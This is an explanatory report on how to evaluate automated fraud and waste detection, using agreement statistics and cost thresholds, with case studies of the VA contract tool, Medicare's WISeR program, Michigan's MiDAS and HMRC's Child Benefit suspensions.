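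Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each officer marks 5 percent of contracts as wasteful. If they did so at random, both would mark the same contract as wasteful in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of cases, and neither would in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5 percent. The officers agree on 94 percent of contracts, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. An officer who marked no contracts as wasteful would agree with officer A on 95 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.

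Kappa also depends on how common waste is. The next table assumes that some contracts really are wasteful and that two reviewers each catch 90 percent of them, wrongly flag 5 percent of the others, and make their mistakes independently of each other.

| Share of contracts that are wasteful | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 86% | 0.72 |
| **5%** | 90% | 0.41 |
| **0.5%** | 90% | 0.07 |

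The reviewers are equally good in every row. If a vendor reports a kappa from a test set that is half waste, the agency therefore won't see that kappa when it uses the system. The same is true of precision.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

If A's verdicts are the reference standard, B has 40 percent precision and 40 percent sensitivity, even though B is as qualified as A. A system as good as B would get the same scores. An evaluator who reports those scores without reporting how much officers A and B agree makes a competent system look bad.

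How high a system could score depends on why the officers disagree. If 125 of the contracts are debatable and any officer would call about 40 percent of them wasteful, no system's expected precision against one officer's verdicts can exceed 40 percent. If instead 19 contracts are obviously wasteful and each officer also marks about 31 others through carelessness, a system that flagged only the 19 would have 100 percent precision and 38 percent sensitivity.

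Both explanations fit A's and B's verdicts, but a third officer would help to tell them apart. All three would agree on about 8 contracts if the disagreement is about value, and on about 19 if it comes from carelessness. A majority vote removes most careless errors but doesn't settle real disputes, because another panel would pick a different set of contracts. For disputed contracts, the evaluator can report the share of reviewers who called each one wasteful instead of forcing a yes or no.

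### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025, a presidential order gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, had tens of thousands of them. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, assigned the VA review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no health care or government experience. He finished the first version of an AI tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged.

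The tool sent each contract to a general-purpose OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one to cancel. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words. Newer models accept far more text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract.

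Lavingia's instructions, which ProPublica published in part, spared contracts that directly supported patient care. The instructions targeted diversity programs, "soft services" and work that VA staff could do. They didn't define a diversity program or a necessary consultant, or explain which contracts the law requires. The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable without any information about normal prices. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

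Some of the mistakes were factual. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and public databases held the correct figures. For one contract, it recorded every detail as "not found", assumed the work was administrative and flagged it anyway. That contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients.

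Other flags were questionable judgments. The model flagged internet service for VA offices as remote from patient care and something staff could probably provide. The prompt listed some kinds of services as easy to bring in-house, which put more than 500 contracts on the list. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that such services are cheaper to contract for. Lavingia accepted that outside firms might do some of the jobs better, and said a hiring freeze prevented the VA from taking on the work.

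An evaluator should score these two types of mistake separately. Each contract has a correct value, so the evaluator can measure the tool's error rate on contract values without a panel of experts. The panel is needed to judge questions such as whether the VA should run its own internet service.

ProPublica also found that the only clarifications added to the prompt in response to past errors were about contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only for missed contracts will tend to lengthen the list, and nothing in the process would reveal a fall in precision.

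Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply follow its output. He said VA staff later corrected the contract values and that people reviewed every contract before canceling it. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said agency experts and senior staff review each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". But staff told ProPublica that they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract in an earlier round of cuts, and one email limited the defense to 255 characters.

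ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had canceled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. The VA put its total cancellations at nearly 600, while Democrats on a Senate committee counted 655, according to ProPublica. Dividing two dozen by the 2,000 flagged contracts would not give the tool's precision, because the list was meant to influence the cancellations and canceling a contract doesn't prove that it was wasteful. ProPublica's examples show that the tool made serious errors but not how often. To measure that, contract experts would have to audit a random sample of flagged and unflagged contracts.

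### Medicare's WISeR program

Medicare's WISeR program checks whether a treatment meets Medicare's written coverage rules, which is a narrower question than whether the treatment is wasteful. The program began on January 1, 2026, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run through 2031 unless the government ends it early. It covers 13 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

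One technology company in each state uses AI to help decide requests for prior authorization, in which a doctor asks before treatment whether Medicare will pay. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews their claims before Medicare pays.

Written rules reduce disagreement but don't remove it, because someone still has to decide whether a patient's records show the required condition. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company can also refuse a request for technical errors or insufficient documents. A refusal is therefore not a finding of waste, just as Minnesota's disenrollment notices were not findings of fraud.

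The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare doesn't spend. For each refusal that counts, CMS calculates

payment = average regional cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount is the share of claims for that service that Medicare's regular contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the program began. If a procedure costs Medicare $4,000 on average and the discount is 3 percent, the company earns $970 for a denial. It earns nothing if it approves the request, if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and succeeds, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal.

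CMS audits the companies' decisions against the coverage rules and measures how quickly the companies respond. These results determine a score that sets the quality multiplier. The multiplier is 100 percent if the score is at least 85, 95 percent if it is from 60 to 84, and 90 percent if it is lower. CMS has also proposed surveys of doctors and patients, and checks on outcomes such as emergency visits and deaths.

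The largest quality penalty is small. In the example, a company with 1,000 payable refusals earns $970,000 with a top score. With the lowest score it earns $873 per refusal, so it could make up the whole loss with 112 extra refusals that nobody successfully contests. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes other safeguards. A company receives one payment per patient and service but has to process unlimited resubmissions at its own expense. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the program, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the quality penalty.

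A clinician must confirm every refusal of a prior authorization request, but software can approve requests alone. This protects patients from wrong refusals more than it protects Medicare from wrong approvals. The clinician's agreement is also weak evidence that the software was right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the program's records, notes that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them.

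### WISeR's results so far

Early approval rates are low. According to AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine, EFF's lawsuit cites a *Washington Post* analysis of Texas, where the company approved 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after human review. The national rate in Medicare's private plans is 92 percent. If the two Texas figures cover the same requests, human reviewers approved 58 percent of those not approved at first. The software may have been too strict, or doctors may have supplied missing records. The comparison with private plans is weak because CMS chose services it considered prone to waste.

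The companies also handle requests very differently. Records that EFF released show that two of them refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix Health, Washington state's reviewer, refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, Ohio's reviewer, told CMS before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. CMS could measure how much the verdict depends on the company by sending the same requests to two of them and calculating kappa.

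Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies within three months of the launch. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. In another letter, it said that 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, when the deadline was three. Zyter, the Arizona company, replied that its problems were technical and hadn't affected its clinical reviews. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish whether any patient lost necessary care.

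The best evidence on the program's effect is a study by Neprash and Barnett in *JAMA*. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports that over the first six months, steroid injections fell by about 15 percent in the six states relative to others, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Services outside the program didn't change significantly, so a general decline in health care use is an unlikely explanation. The data included patients who weren't on Medicare, and if the program affected only half of the patients, the drop among that half would be twice as large.

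But the study measured how many procedures took place, not how many were wasteful. Use would also fall if the companies refused requests at random, or if doctors stopped asking because of the paperwork. To find out whether the procedures that didn't happen were wasteful, clinicians would have to review a sample of the refused and abandoned requests. CMS's audits could help answer this, and according to the Becker's article *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, lawmakers have asked when CMS will share the first findings.

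The number of procedures may also be a poor guide to spending. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the program's services, and that rising prices drive most of the growth. An evaluation should therefore report accuracy separately for skin substitutes, or thousands of decisions about cheaper injections will dominate the average.

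CMS also plans to exempt doctors who meet the rules. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reported that exemptions would begin in Washington state in July. A doctor needs an approval rate of 90 percent on at least 10 requests. The company itself decides which requests to approve, so its mistaken refusals count against the doctor. With only 10 requests, a doctor whose requests pass 80 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of qualifying. As good doctors become exempt, the refusal rate among the rest should rise even if the company's accuracy stays the same.

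### Why appeals don't measure the error rate

Critics of prior authorization often cite how often appeals reverse denials. The House Democrats' letter cites a 2018 inspector general's report that put the rate at 75 percent for Medicare's private plans. That rate leaves out denials that no one appealed. The Hertel Report, a health insurance newsletter, describes an analysis by Archelle Georgiou, a former health care executive. In the limited data she could find, patients and doctors appealed only 7 percent of denied claims, and two-thirds of those appeals succeeded.

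At those rates, 1,000 denials lead to 70 appeals and about 47 reversals. Even if every appeal were decided correctly, very different error rates could produce those numbers.

| | If 20% of denials are wrong | If 60% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong denials** | 200 | 600 |
| **Wrong denials appealed and reversed** | 47 | 47 |
| **Correct denials** | 800 | 400 |
| **Correct denials appealed and upheld** | 23 | 23 |
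| **Share of appeals that succeed** | 67% | 67% |

In the left column, people appeal 24 percent of wrong denials and 3 percent of correct ones. In the right column, they appeal 8 percent of wrong denials and 6 percent of correct ones. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the left column may seem more natural, but some patients are too ill to fight even a plainly wrong denial.

A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer was wrong, either. The doctor may have added a missing record, or the second reviewer may have judged a debatable case differently. The two contract officers, for example, would each reverse 30 of the other's 50 verdicts of waste.

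Appeals will probably reveal even less about WISeR. A doctor whose request the company refuses can resubmit it or ask to speak to a clinician, but can't appeal until they have performed the procedure, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. Few are likely to do that for an expensive implant. So when the company wrongly refuses a request, the procedure usually never happens and the company keeps its payment.

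### Testing a language-model auditor

A scoring model always gives the same claim the same score, and evaluators can find its errors by comparing its scores with the labels. A language model can give different answers to the same file, invent a figure, or write a persuasive reason for a verdict the file doesn't support. CMS called the evidence for AI in prior authorization "nascent". It cited a pilot in which a machine-learning model came close to a group of physicians on spinal surgery requests. It also cited an insurer's tool that could process 88 percent of hip and knee requests in real time, which shows speed but not accuracy.

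At least three qualified reviewers should judge each file in the test sample without seeing the model's answer or one another's. The evaluator then compares the model's average kappa with the reviewers to the reviewers' average kappa with one another. If contract officers average 0.37 with one another and the model averages 0.35 with them, the model is about as good as another officer on these files. If the model averages 0.10, the difficulty of the task doesn't account for the gap. The sample should include files the model did not flag.

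A model can flag different files each time it runs. Suppose it reads 1,000 files twice and flags 100 each time, but only 60 are the same. The two runs agree on 92 percent of files, with a kappa of 0.56. An agency that ran the model once would be acting on 40 flags that another run would have dropped. Engineers can often make the output repeat by turning off the model's random choices, but that can hide the instability. Evaluators should also reorder the documents in a file and reword the instructions without changing their meaning, because a verdict that changes with the wording isn't a sound reason to cancel a contract. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a model that reads only the first five pages of each file will miss the same things every time.

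The model should quote the passage behind each flag and give its location, so that a simple program can check that the words are in the file. A person should then check a sample to see whether the passages support the verdicts, since a real quotation can still be irrelevant. The agency should take amounts and dates from its own databases. If the model has to extract them, the agency should list the most common values, which would have revealed the 1,100 contracts recorded as worth exactly $34 million each. If the model finds no information about what a contract is for, the system should send the file to a person without flagging it.

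Evaluators can plant seeded cases, which are files with known answers, among the real ones. Examples include two contracts for the same service at the same clinic, or an invoice at twice the agreed price. They should place the clues at different depths in the files. The VA tool would have missed a clue on page 40, and a test with clues only on the first page would not have revealed that flaw. Evaluators also need harmless files that look suspicious, such as a maintenance contract with a vague title, to measure how often the system flags files wrongly.

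If the model catches 54 of 60 planted cases, its estimated sensitivity to such cases is 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 80 to 95 percent. This result applies only to the types of waste that the evaluators thought to plant, and they can plant only cases with an agreed answer. They therefore use planted cases to test whether the model reads carefully and the panel to test its judgment.

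An agency has to repeat these tests whenever the vendor changes the model or someone edits the instructions, as DOGE staff did. Many agencies may not be ready for that. In a 2023 survey of 24 federal agencies, GAO found that a third didn't regularly monitor or evaluate their antifraud work, and half didn't regularly make changes in response to the results.

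## What does a wrong flag cost, and how certain should a system be before it acts?

An agency that knows how often its flags are wrong still has to decide how many wrong flags to accept. The answer depends on what happens after a flag. If a reviewer reads the file and closes it, an honest claimant may never notice, but if the agency stops a payment or demands money back, one mistake can cost a family more than the agency hoped to save.

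### Who pays for a wrong flag

| Cost | Who pays | How to put a price on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Review time** | The agency | Staff hours times pay |
| **Proving eligibility** | The claimant | Hours times wages, plus copies and travel |
| **Delayed or stopped payment** | The claimant, or a care provider waiting for money, as in Minnesota | Interest, late fees, lost business |
| **Wrongful debt** | The claimant, then the agency if it repays | Money taken, plus interest |
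| **Legal effort** | Both sides | Lawyers' fees and hearing time |
| **Lost care or housing** | The patient or tenant, and other public services | Partly, from treatment and shelter costs |
| **Lost trust** | The agency, and eligible people who stop claiming | No good price |

Evaluators usually estimate the simpler costs of a wrong flag from wages and receipts. Suppose a wrong flag delays an honest claimant's $2,000 payment by a month. She spends four hours collecting records and phoning the agency, worth $100 at $25 an hour, and $20 on copies and travel. Borrowing $2,000 for the month at 18 percent a year costs her $30, which brings the total to $150. If she also loses two days' pay ($400), pays a $50 late fee on her rent and spends $200 on a lawyer, the total is $800.

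The serious harms are harder to put a dollar figure on. An evaluator can estimate the cost of an eviction, but few agencies record how many people lose their homes after a wrong flag. A dollar matters more to a family without savings than to a state agency, so some economists give claimants' losses extra weight. Counting those losses double would raise the $150 to $300.

A missed fraud costs money too. The program loses the payment and often later ones, and other people may copy a scheme that works. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), most claimants of the UK's Child Benefit, a weekly payment to families, don't have to confirm that they are still eligible until the child turns 16. A family that moves abroad without telling the government could therefore be paid for years. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that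 runs the benefit, estimated Child Benefit losses from fraud and error at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2.0 percent of spending.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Let B be the benefit from catching a true case, C the harm to an honest claimant and R the cost of a review. The agency pays R whatever the reviewer finds, so the expected gain from acting on the claim is

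gain = p × B − (1 − p) × C − R

The gain is positive when p × (B + C) is greater than C + R. The agency should therefore act when

p > (C + R) ÷ (B + C)

If B is $2,000, R is $100 and C is $150, the threshold is 250 ÷ 2,150, or 11.6 percent. If C rises to $800, the threshold rises to 900 ÷ 2,800, or 32 percent.

The insurer with a million claims flagged 4,500 fraudulent claims and 49,750 honest ones, so its precision was 8.3 percent, below even the lower threshold. Here are its results with C at $150, next to those of a system with 99 percent specificity.

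| | 95% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit from 4,500 frauds caught** | $9.0 million | $9.0 million |
| **Harm to honest claimants** | −$7.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| **Reviews** | −$5.4 million | −$1.4 million |
| **Net result** | −$3.9 million | $6.1 million |

With C at $800, even the system with 99 percent specificity would lose about $0.4 million.

The insurer would record a gain of $3.6 million from the system with 95 percent specificity, because honest claimants pay the $7.5 million. An agency that counts only its own costs will therefore flag too many people, even if its arithmetic is correct.

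When people can't agree on C, the evaluator can calculate the highest value at which the system still pays off. Dividing the $3.6 million by the 49,750 wrong flags gives about $72. Anyone who wants to keep the system has to believe that a wrong flag costs an honest person less than $72, a claim that is easier to debate than an abstract value for stress or trust.

### The average flag and the next flag

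The threshold applies to each claim's probability of fraud, while a system's precision is the average probability across all the claims it flags. Suppose the insurer's software also ranks the 54,250 claims it flags.

| | Top 10,000 flags | Other 44,250 flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Frauds** | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| **Precision** | 30% | 3.4% |
| **Net result, with C at $150** | $3.95 million | −$7.8 million |

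The insurer should act only on the top group. If it had looked only at the average of 8.3 percent, it would have concluded that it should scrap the system.

A system's overall precision can also be above the threshold even when many of its flags do more harm than good. The system with 99 percent specificity has a precision of 31 percent, well above the 11.6 percent threshold. But if its top 5,000 flags contain 3,800 of the frauds, the other 9,450 contain 700, a precision of 7.4 percent. Dropping those flags would raise the gain from $6.1 million to $6.9 million. The insurer should therefore choose a cutoff by looking at the claims just above it, and keep lowering it until the next claim's probability of fraud is no higher than the threshold.

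### Different actions need different thresholds

B, C and R all depend on what the agency does to the claimant. The figures here are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic.

| Action | B | C | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Letter asking for one document** | $1,000 | $20 | $5 | 2.5% |
| **Payment hold and review** | $2,000 | $150 | $100 | 11.6% |
| **Fraud finding with penalties** | $5,000 | $20,000 | $500 | 82% |

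Some fraudsters will answer the letter with a forged document, which lowers the letter's benefit, but sending it still makes sense at a probability too low to justify a fraud finding. An agency can send the letter first, update the probability when the answer arrives, and take the next step only if the claim passes the threshold for that step. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, whatever the formula gives.

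The low threshold for a letter is justified only if people can safely ignore it. If the agency treats silence as an admission of fraud, some people who moved house or missed an email will suffer the $20,000 harm, and the letter needs a much higher threshold.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers have a standard way to apply this reasoning to a whole test. In *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin defined net benefit as

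net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people tested, TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and t is the threshold probability for acting. The last term, t ÷ (1 − t), is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. A doctor who orders a biopsy once the risk of cancer reaches 10 percent accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so each false positive subtracts one-ninth of a true positive.

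At the insurer's threshold of 11.6 percent, the exchange rate is about 0.13. The system with 99 percent specificity has a net benefit of 0.0032, equivalent to catching 3,200 frauds per million claims with no false flags. Each caught fraud is worth $1,900 after subtracting its review cost, so the total is again $6.1 million. The threshold already includes the cost of reviews, so the formula doesn't need a separate term for it.

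A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of flagging everyone and of flagging nobody. Flagging nobody always scores zero. This table gives points on the insurer's curves, in net frauds caught per million claims.

| Threshold | 95% specificity | 99% specificity | Flag every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 4,000 | 4,400 | −5,100 |
| **5%** | 1,900 | 4,000 | −47,000 |
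| **11.6%** | −2,000 | 3,200 | −126,000 |
| **32.1%** | −19,000 | −200 | −466,000 |

A buyer who can't settle on a value for C can still use the table. The system with 99 percent specificity is better at every threshold, and it beats flagging nobody at any threshold up to 31 percent. Checking every claim is worthwhile only if the threshold is below the base rate of 0.5 percent. If a vendor's system produces probabilities, the curve should use each threshold as the cutoff for flagging claims.

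The decision curve formula gives every claimant the same B and C, although a month's delay can be a nuisance for one family and a disaster for another. An agency can draw separate curves for groups that would suffer very different harm, but only if it can identify them. The curve also doesn't show which threshold is right, and a vendor can choose to publish only the thresholds at which its product looks good.

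The probabilities also have to be accurate. The earlier score of 90 percent would pass every threshold in the table above, but it would be a bad reason to stop a payment because the claim's real probability of fraud was about 4 percent. Net benefit, like precision, has to be measured at the real base rate. An agency with too few reviewers may have to set its cutoff well above the threshold, based on how many cases its staff can handle.

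Some people will object that no amount of recovered money can make up for falsely accusing someone of fraud. We can't settle that with the formula, but we can use it to see how much weight an agency's current practice implicitly gives to a false accusation.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could find fraud, impose a penalty and collect the money without a human decision. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees.

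According to the court, when MiDAS found a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a benefit claim, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who used email had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they didn't answer in time, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It also recorded fraud if they chose certain answers, even if they indicated that the mistake was unintentional. It then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, the system could seize tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from wages.

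Many of the mismatches weren't real. According to another opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency spread a person's income evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in January and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the weeks when she truthfully reported no income.

Michigan stopped its automatic unemployment fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

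| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer alone** | 40,195 | 85% |
| **Computer, then referred to an investigator** | 22,589 | 44% |
| **Total** | 62,784 | 70% |

Most accounts, including a letter to the state auditor from the agency's director, Dale (2023), instead quote an error rate of 93 percent. That figure comes from an early batch of computer-only cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases. If those cases are among the 40,195, the state reversed about 74 percent of the rest. The 85 percent figure is the better one for decisions made by the computer alone. All of these are false discovery rates.

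According to the Talent Investment Agency, in most of the reversed cases the claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding possible overpayments than at finding fraud. A letter asking about the wages would have been a reasonable response to many of its flags, but the agency used them to make fraud findings. On the invented figures above, a fraud finding needs an 82 percent probability of fraud, but only 15 percent of the computer's findings held up.

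The court records show what a wrong finding could cost a claimant. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, didn't answer a questionnaire the agency had posted to her online account. MiDAS turned an alleged overpayment of $7,095 into a demand for $34,475, and she later filed for bankruptcy. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later, it concluded that he had been eligible and returned the money.

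The state refunded $20.8 million, about $470 per reversed case. The refunds understate the harm because they cover only the money the state had taken, not what people went through without it. Michigan Public (2022) quoted one claimant who had worked 12-hour days to make up for the lost money. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

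A class action that began in September 2015 ended with a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, so the average was under $7,000 each. The group was so small because the court had limited it to people from whom the agency first took money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

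The claimants did worse in federal court. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* The judges noted that each plaintiff had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before losing any money. They did not decide whether the notices were good enough.

Michigan later erred in the other direction. In April 2020, as pandemic claims poured in, the agency's leaders gave the governor's office a choice between paying quickly and risking overpayments, according to WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). An audit found that the agency had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, Bridge Michigan reported. The estimated $3.9 billion in improper payments was about a tenth of the $39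 billion the state paid out. Delaying everyone's benefits in a lockdown would also have done great harm, so the right threshold for paying a claim was probably lower than in normal times, but that didn't justify dropping checks that took little effort.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar averaging error on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019 the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. People with irregular work could appear to owe money, and many had to disprove the debt themselves. The method used no AI. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

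### The UK's Child Benefit suspensions

In 2024, HMRC ran a pilot to find Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. It matched a sample of 200,000 claimants against the passenger details that airlines submit to the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, before departure. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC excluded anyone whose payroll tax records showed that they were still working in the UK, then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove where they lived. It judged 61 percent of them ineligible.

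In August 2025 HMRC began a much larger rollout with two deliberate changes. It moved the payroll check to the end of the process, because it had only temporary staff available and considered the check too complicated for them. It also sent people who had traveled to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. By accident, the records also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started.

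By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The flight records included people who had booked but never flown, and did not show the return journeys of people who flew out and came home by ferry. Someone who flew from Northern Ireland and returned through the Republic of Ireland appeared not to have come back. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate.

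| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches investigated** | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| **Ineligible** | 54% | 38% |
| **Eligible after an enquiry** | 34% | 37% |
| **Cleared by the payroll check** | 13% | 22% |
| **Still open** | 0% | 3% |

In the rollout, about 14,200 claimants (59 percent) turned out to be eligible or still employed in the UK. The payroll check cleared 5,327 of them, and HMRC would not have suspended their payments if it had run the check first. Excluding everyone the check cleared, 61 percent of settled cases were ineligible in the pilot, compared with about 51 percent in the rollout.

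HMRC explains that it began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some of those it cleared may have been ineligible. It probably also stopped paying some eligible people, because it ended payments to people who never replied, and some of them may still have lived in the UK.

The published non-compliance rate rose sharply as the enquiries closed. In January 2026, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC had found under 5 percent of claimants non-compliant, with 5,600 cases still open. In March HMRC told Parliament that the figure was 40 percent. A summary of the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to errors in how HMRC had recorded its data. An estimate of the exercise's precision based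 on the January figure would have been far too low.

On average, the exercise still looks worthwhile. HMRC estimates gross savings of £60 million from the rollout. If that estimate is right, the savings come to about £4,200 for each eligible person whose payments HMRC suspended, and few of them are likely to have suffered that much harm.

But that average doesn't justify suspending payments before making enquiries. HMRC could have sent the same letter and kept paying for a month while it waited for a reply, as it has done since March 2026. For a family with one child, the extra month would cost about £117 at 2026–27 rates, and HMRC could try to recover it from those who proved ineligible. Given the rollout's mix of eligible and ineligible claimants, suspending first was the better choice only if a wrong suspension cost an eligible family less than about £75. Losing weeks of income and having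 to collect bank statements, school letters and medical records probably cost most wrongly suspended families more than that.

HMRC's own measures would not have revealed this. HMRC projected a return of £14 for every £1 it spent, well above the British government's usual minimum of £3, but that calculation leaves out what claimants spend or lose. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors how long families had waited on average for their payments to resume. It pointed out that it had paid little compensation, £3,200 to 51 people. That is about 23 pence for each eligible person whose payments it suspended, but only people who complain are likely to be compensated, so the figure is almost useless as a measure of harm.

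### Does human review remove the harm?

Agencies often answer criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making and that its staff decided on every suspension. Those staff still suspended payments to about 14,200 people who should have kept them. They relied on the travel records without the payroll information that would have shown many of the flags to be wrong.

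The MiDAS review shows that the state reversed 85 percent of the fraud findings the computer made alone and 44 percent of those it had referred to an investigator. Investigators probably helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But 44 percent is still a very high error rate for fraud accusations, and it means that close to 10,000 findings were wrong even with a person involved.

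One reason is that the staff often relied on the same rules and data as the software. The district court found that employees could make fraud decisions using the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't reply. In an interim count of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 percent of the reversals to averaging wages over a quarter. A reviewer who checks a flag against the same averaged wages will nearly always agree with it.

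Office procedures can also discourage staff from disagreeing with a system. According to the court, a consulting company had advised Michigan to have examiners review the system's recommended decisions. Only cases where the examiner disagreed would go to a manager for approval. The company also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. Michigan went further than this advice and let the computer decide alone. The state has since banned fraud findings based only on mismatches that a computer identified.

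Independent reviewers with new information often overrule flags, as they seem to have done in Texas under Medicare's WISeR program. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported the Michigan auditor general's finding that judges upheld only 8 percent of the state unemployment agency's fraud findings on appeal, compared with 21 percent of its decisions in cases that didn't involve fraud. But in the period the state later reviewed, appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases and nobody appealed another 62,784, so an independent judge looked at about 7 percent of them.

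The share of flags that reviewers reject is informative only when compared with the share that are wrong. The insurer's flags are wrong 92 percent of the time, so good reviewers should reject about 92 percent of them. If they reject half, they uphold about 27,000 flags when only 4,500 are correct, and at least 22,600 honest people will lose their money, even though rejecting half may look like vigorous oversight.

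The threshold formula can include the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a payment hold costs an honest claimant $150, and a wrong denial then costs her the $2,000 she was owed. If reviewers wrongly uphold a share u of the false flags, the average harm is

C = $150 + u × $2,000

| Share of false flags that reviewers uphold | C | Threshold | Net result at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | $150 | 11.6% | $6.1 million |
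| **10%** | $350 | 19% | $4.1 million |
| **40%** | $950 | 36% | −$1.9 million |

Even perfect reviewers would not prevent the $150 harm, because the payment is already late by the time they clear it. The only way to avoid that harm is to check before holding the payment, as HMRC did in its pilot.

An agency can estimate u by reviewing a second time random samples of both the flags that reviewers upheld and those they rejected. To find out whether the flag itself sways reviewers, it can give the same files to two groups of staff and show the flag to only one. If the group that sees the flag denies 30 percent of the honest claims and the other group denies 10 percent, the flag accounts for the difference, and the agency should have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the system's output.

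## Are the reported savings real?

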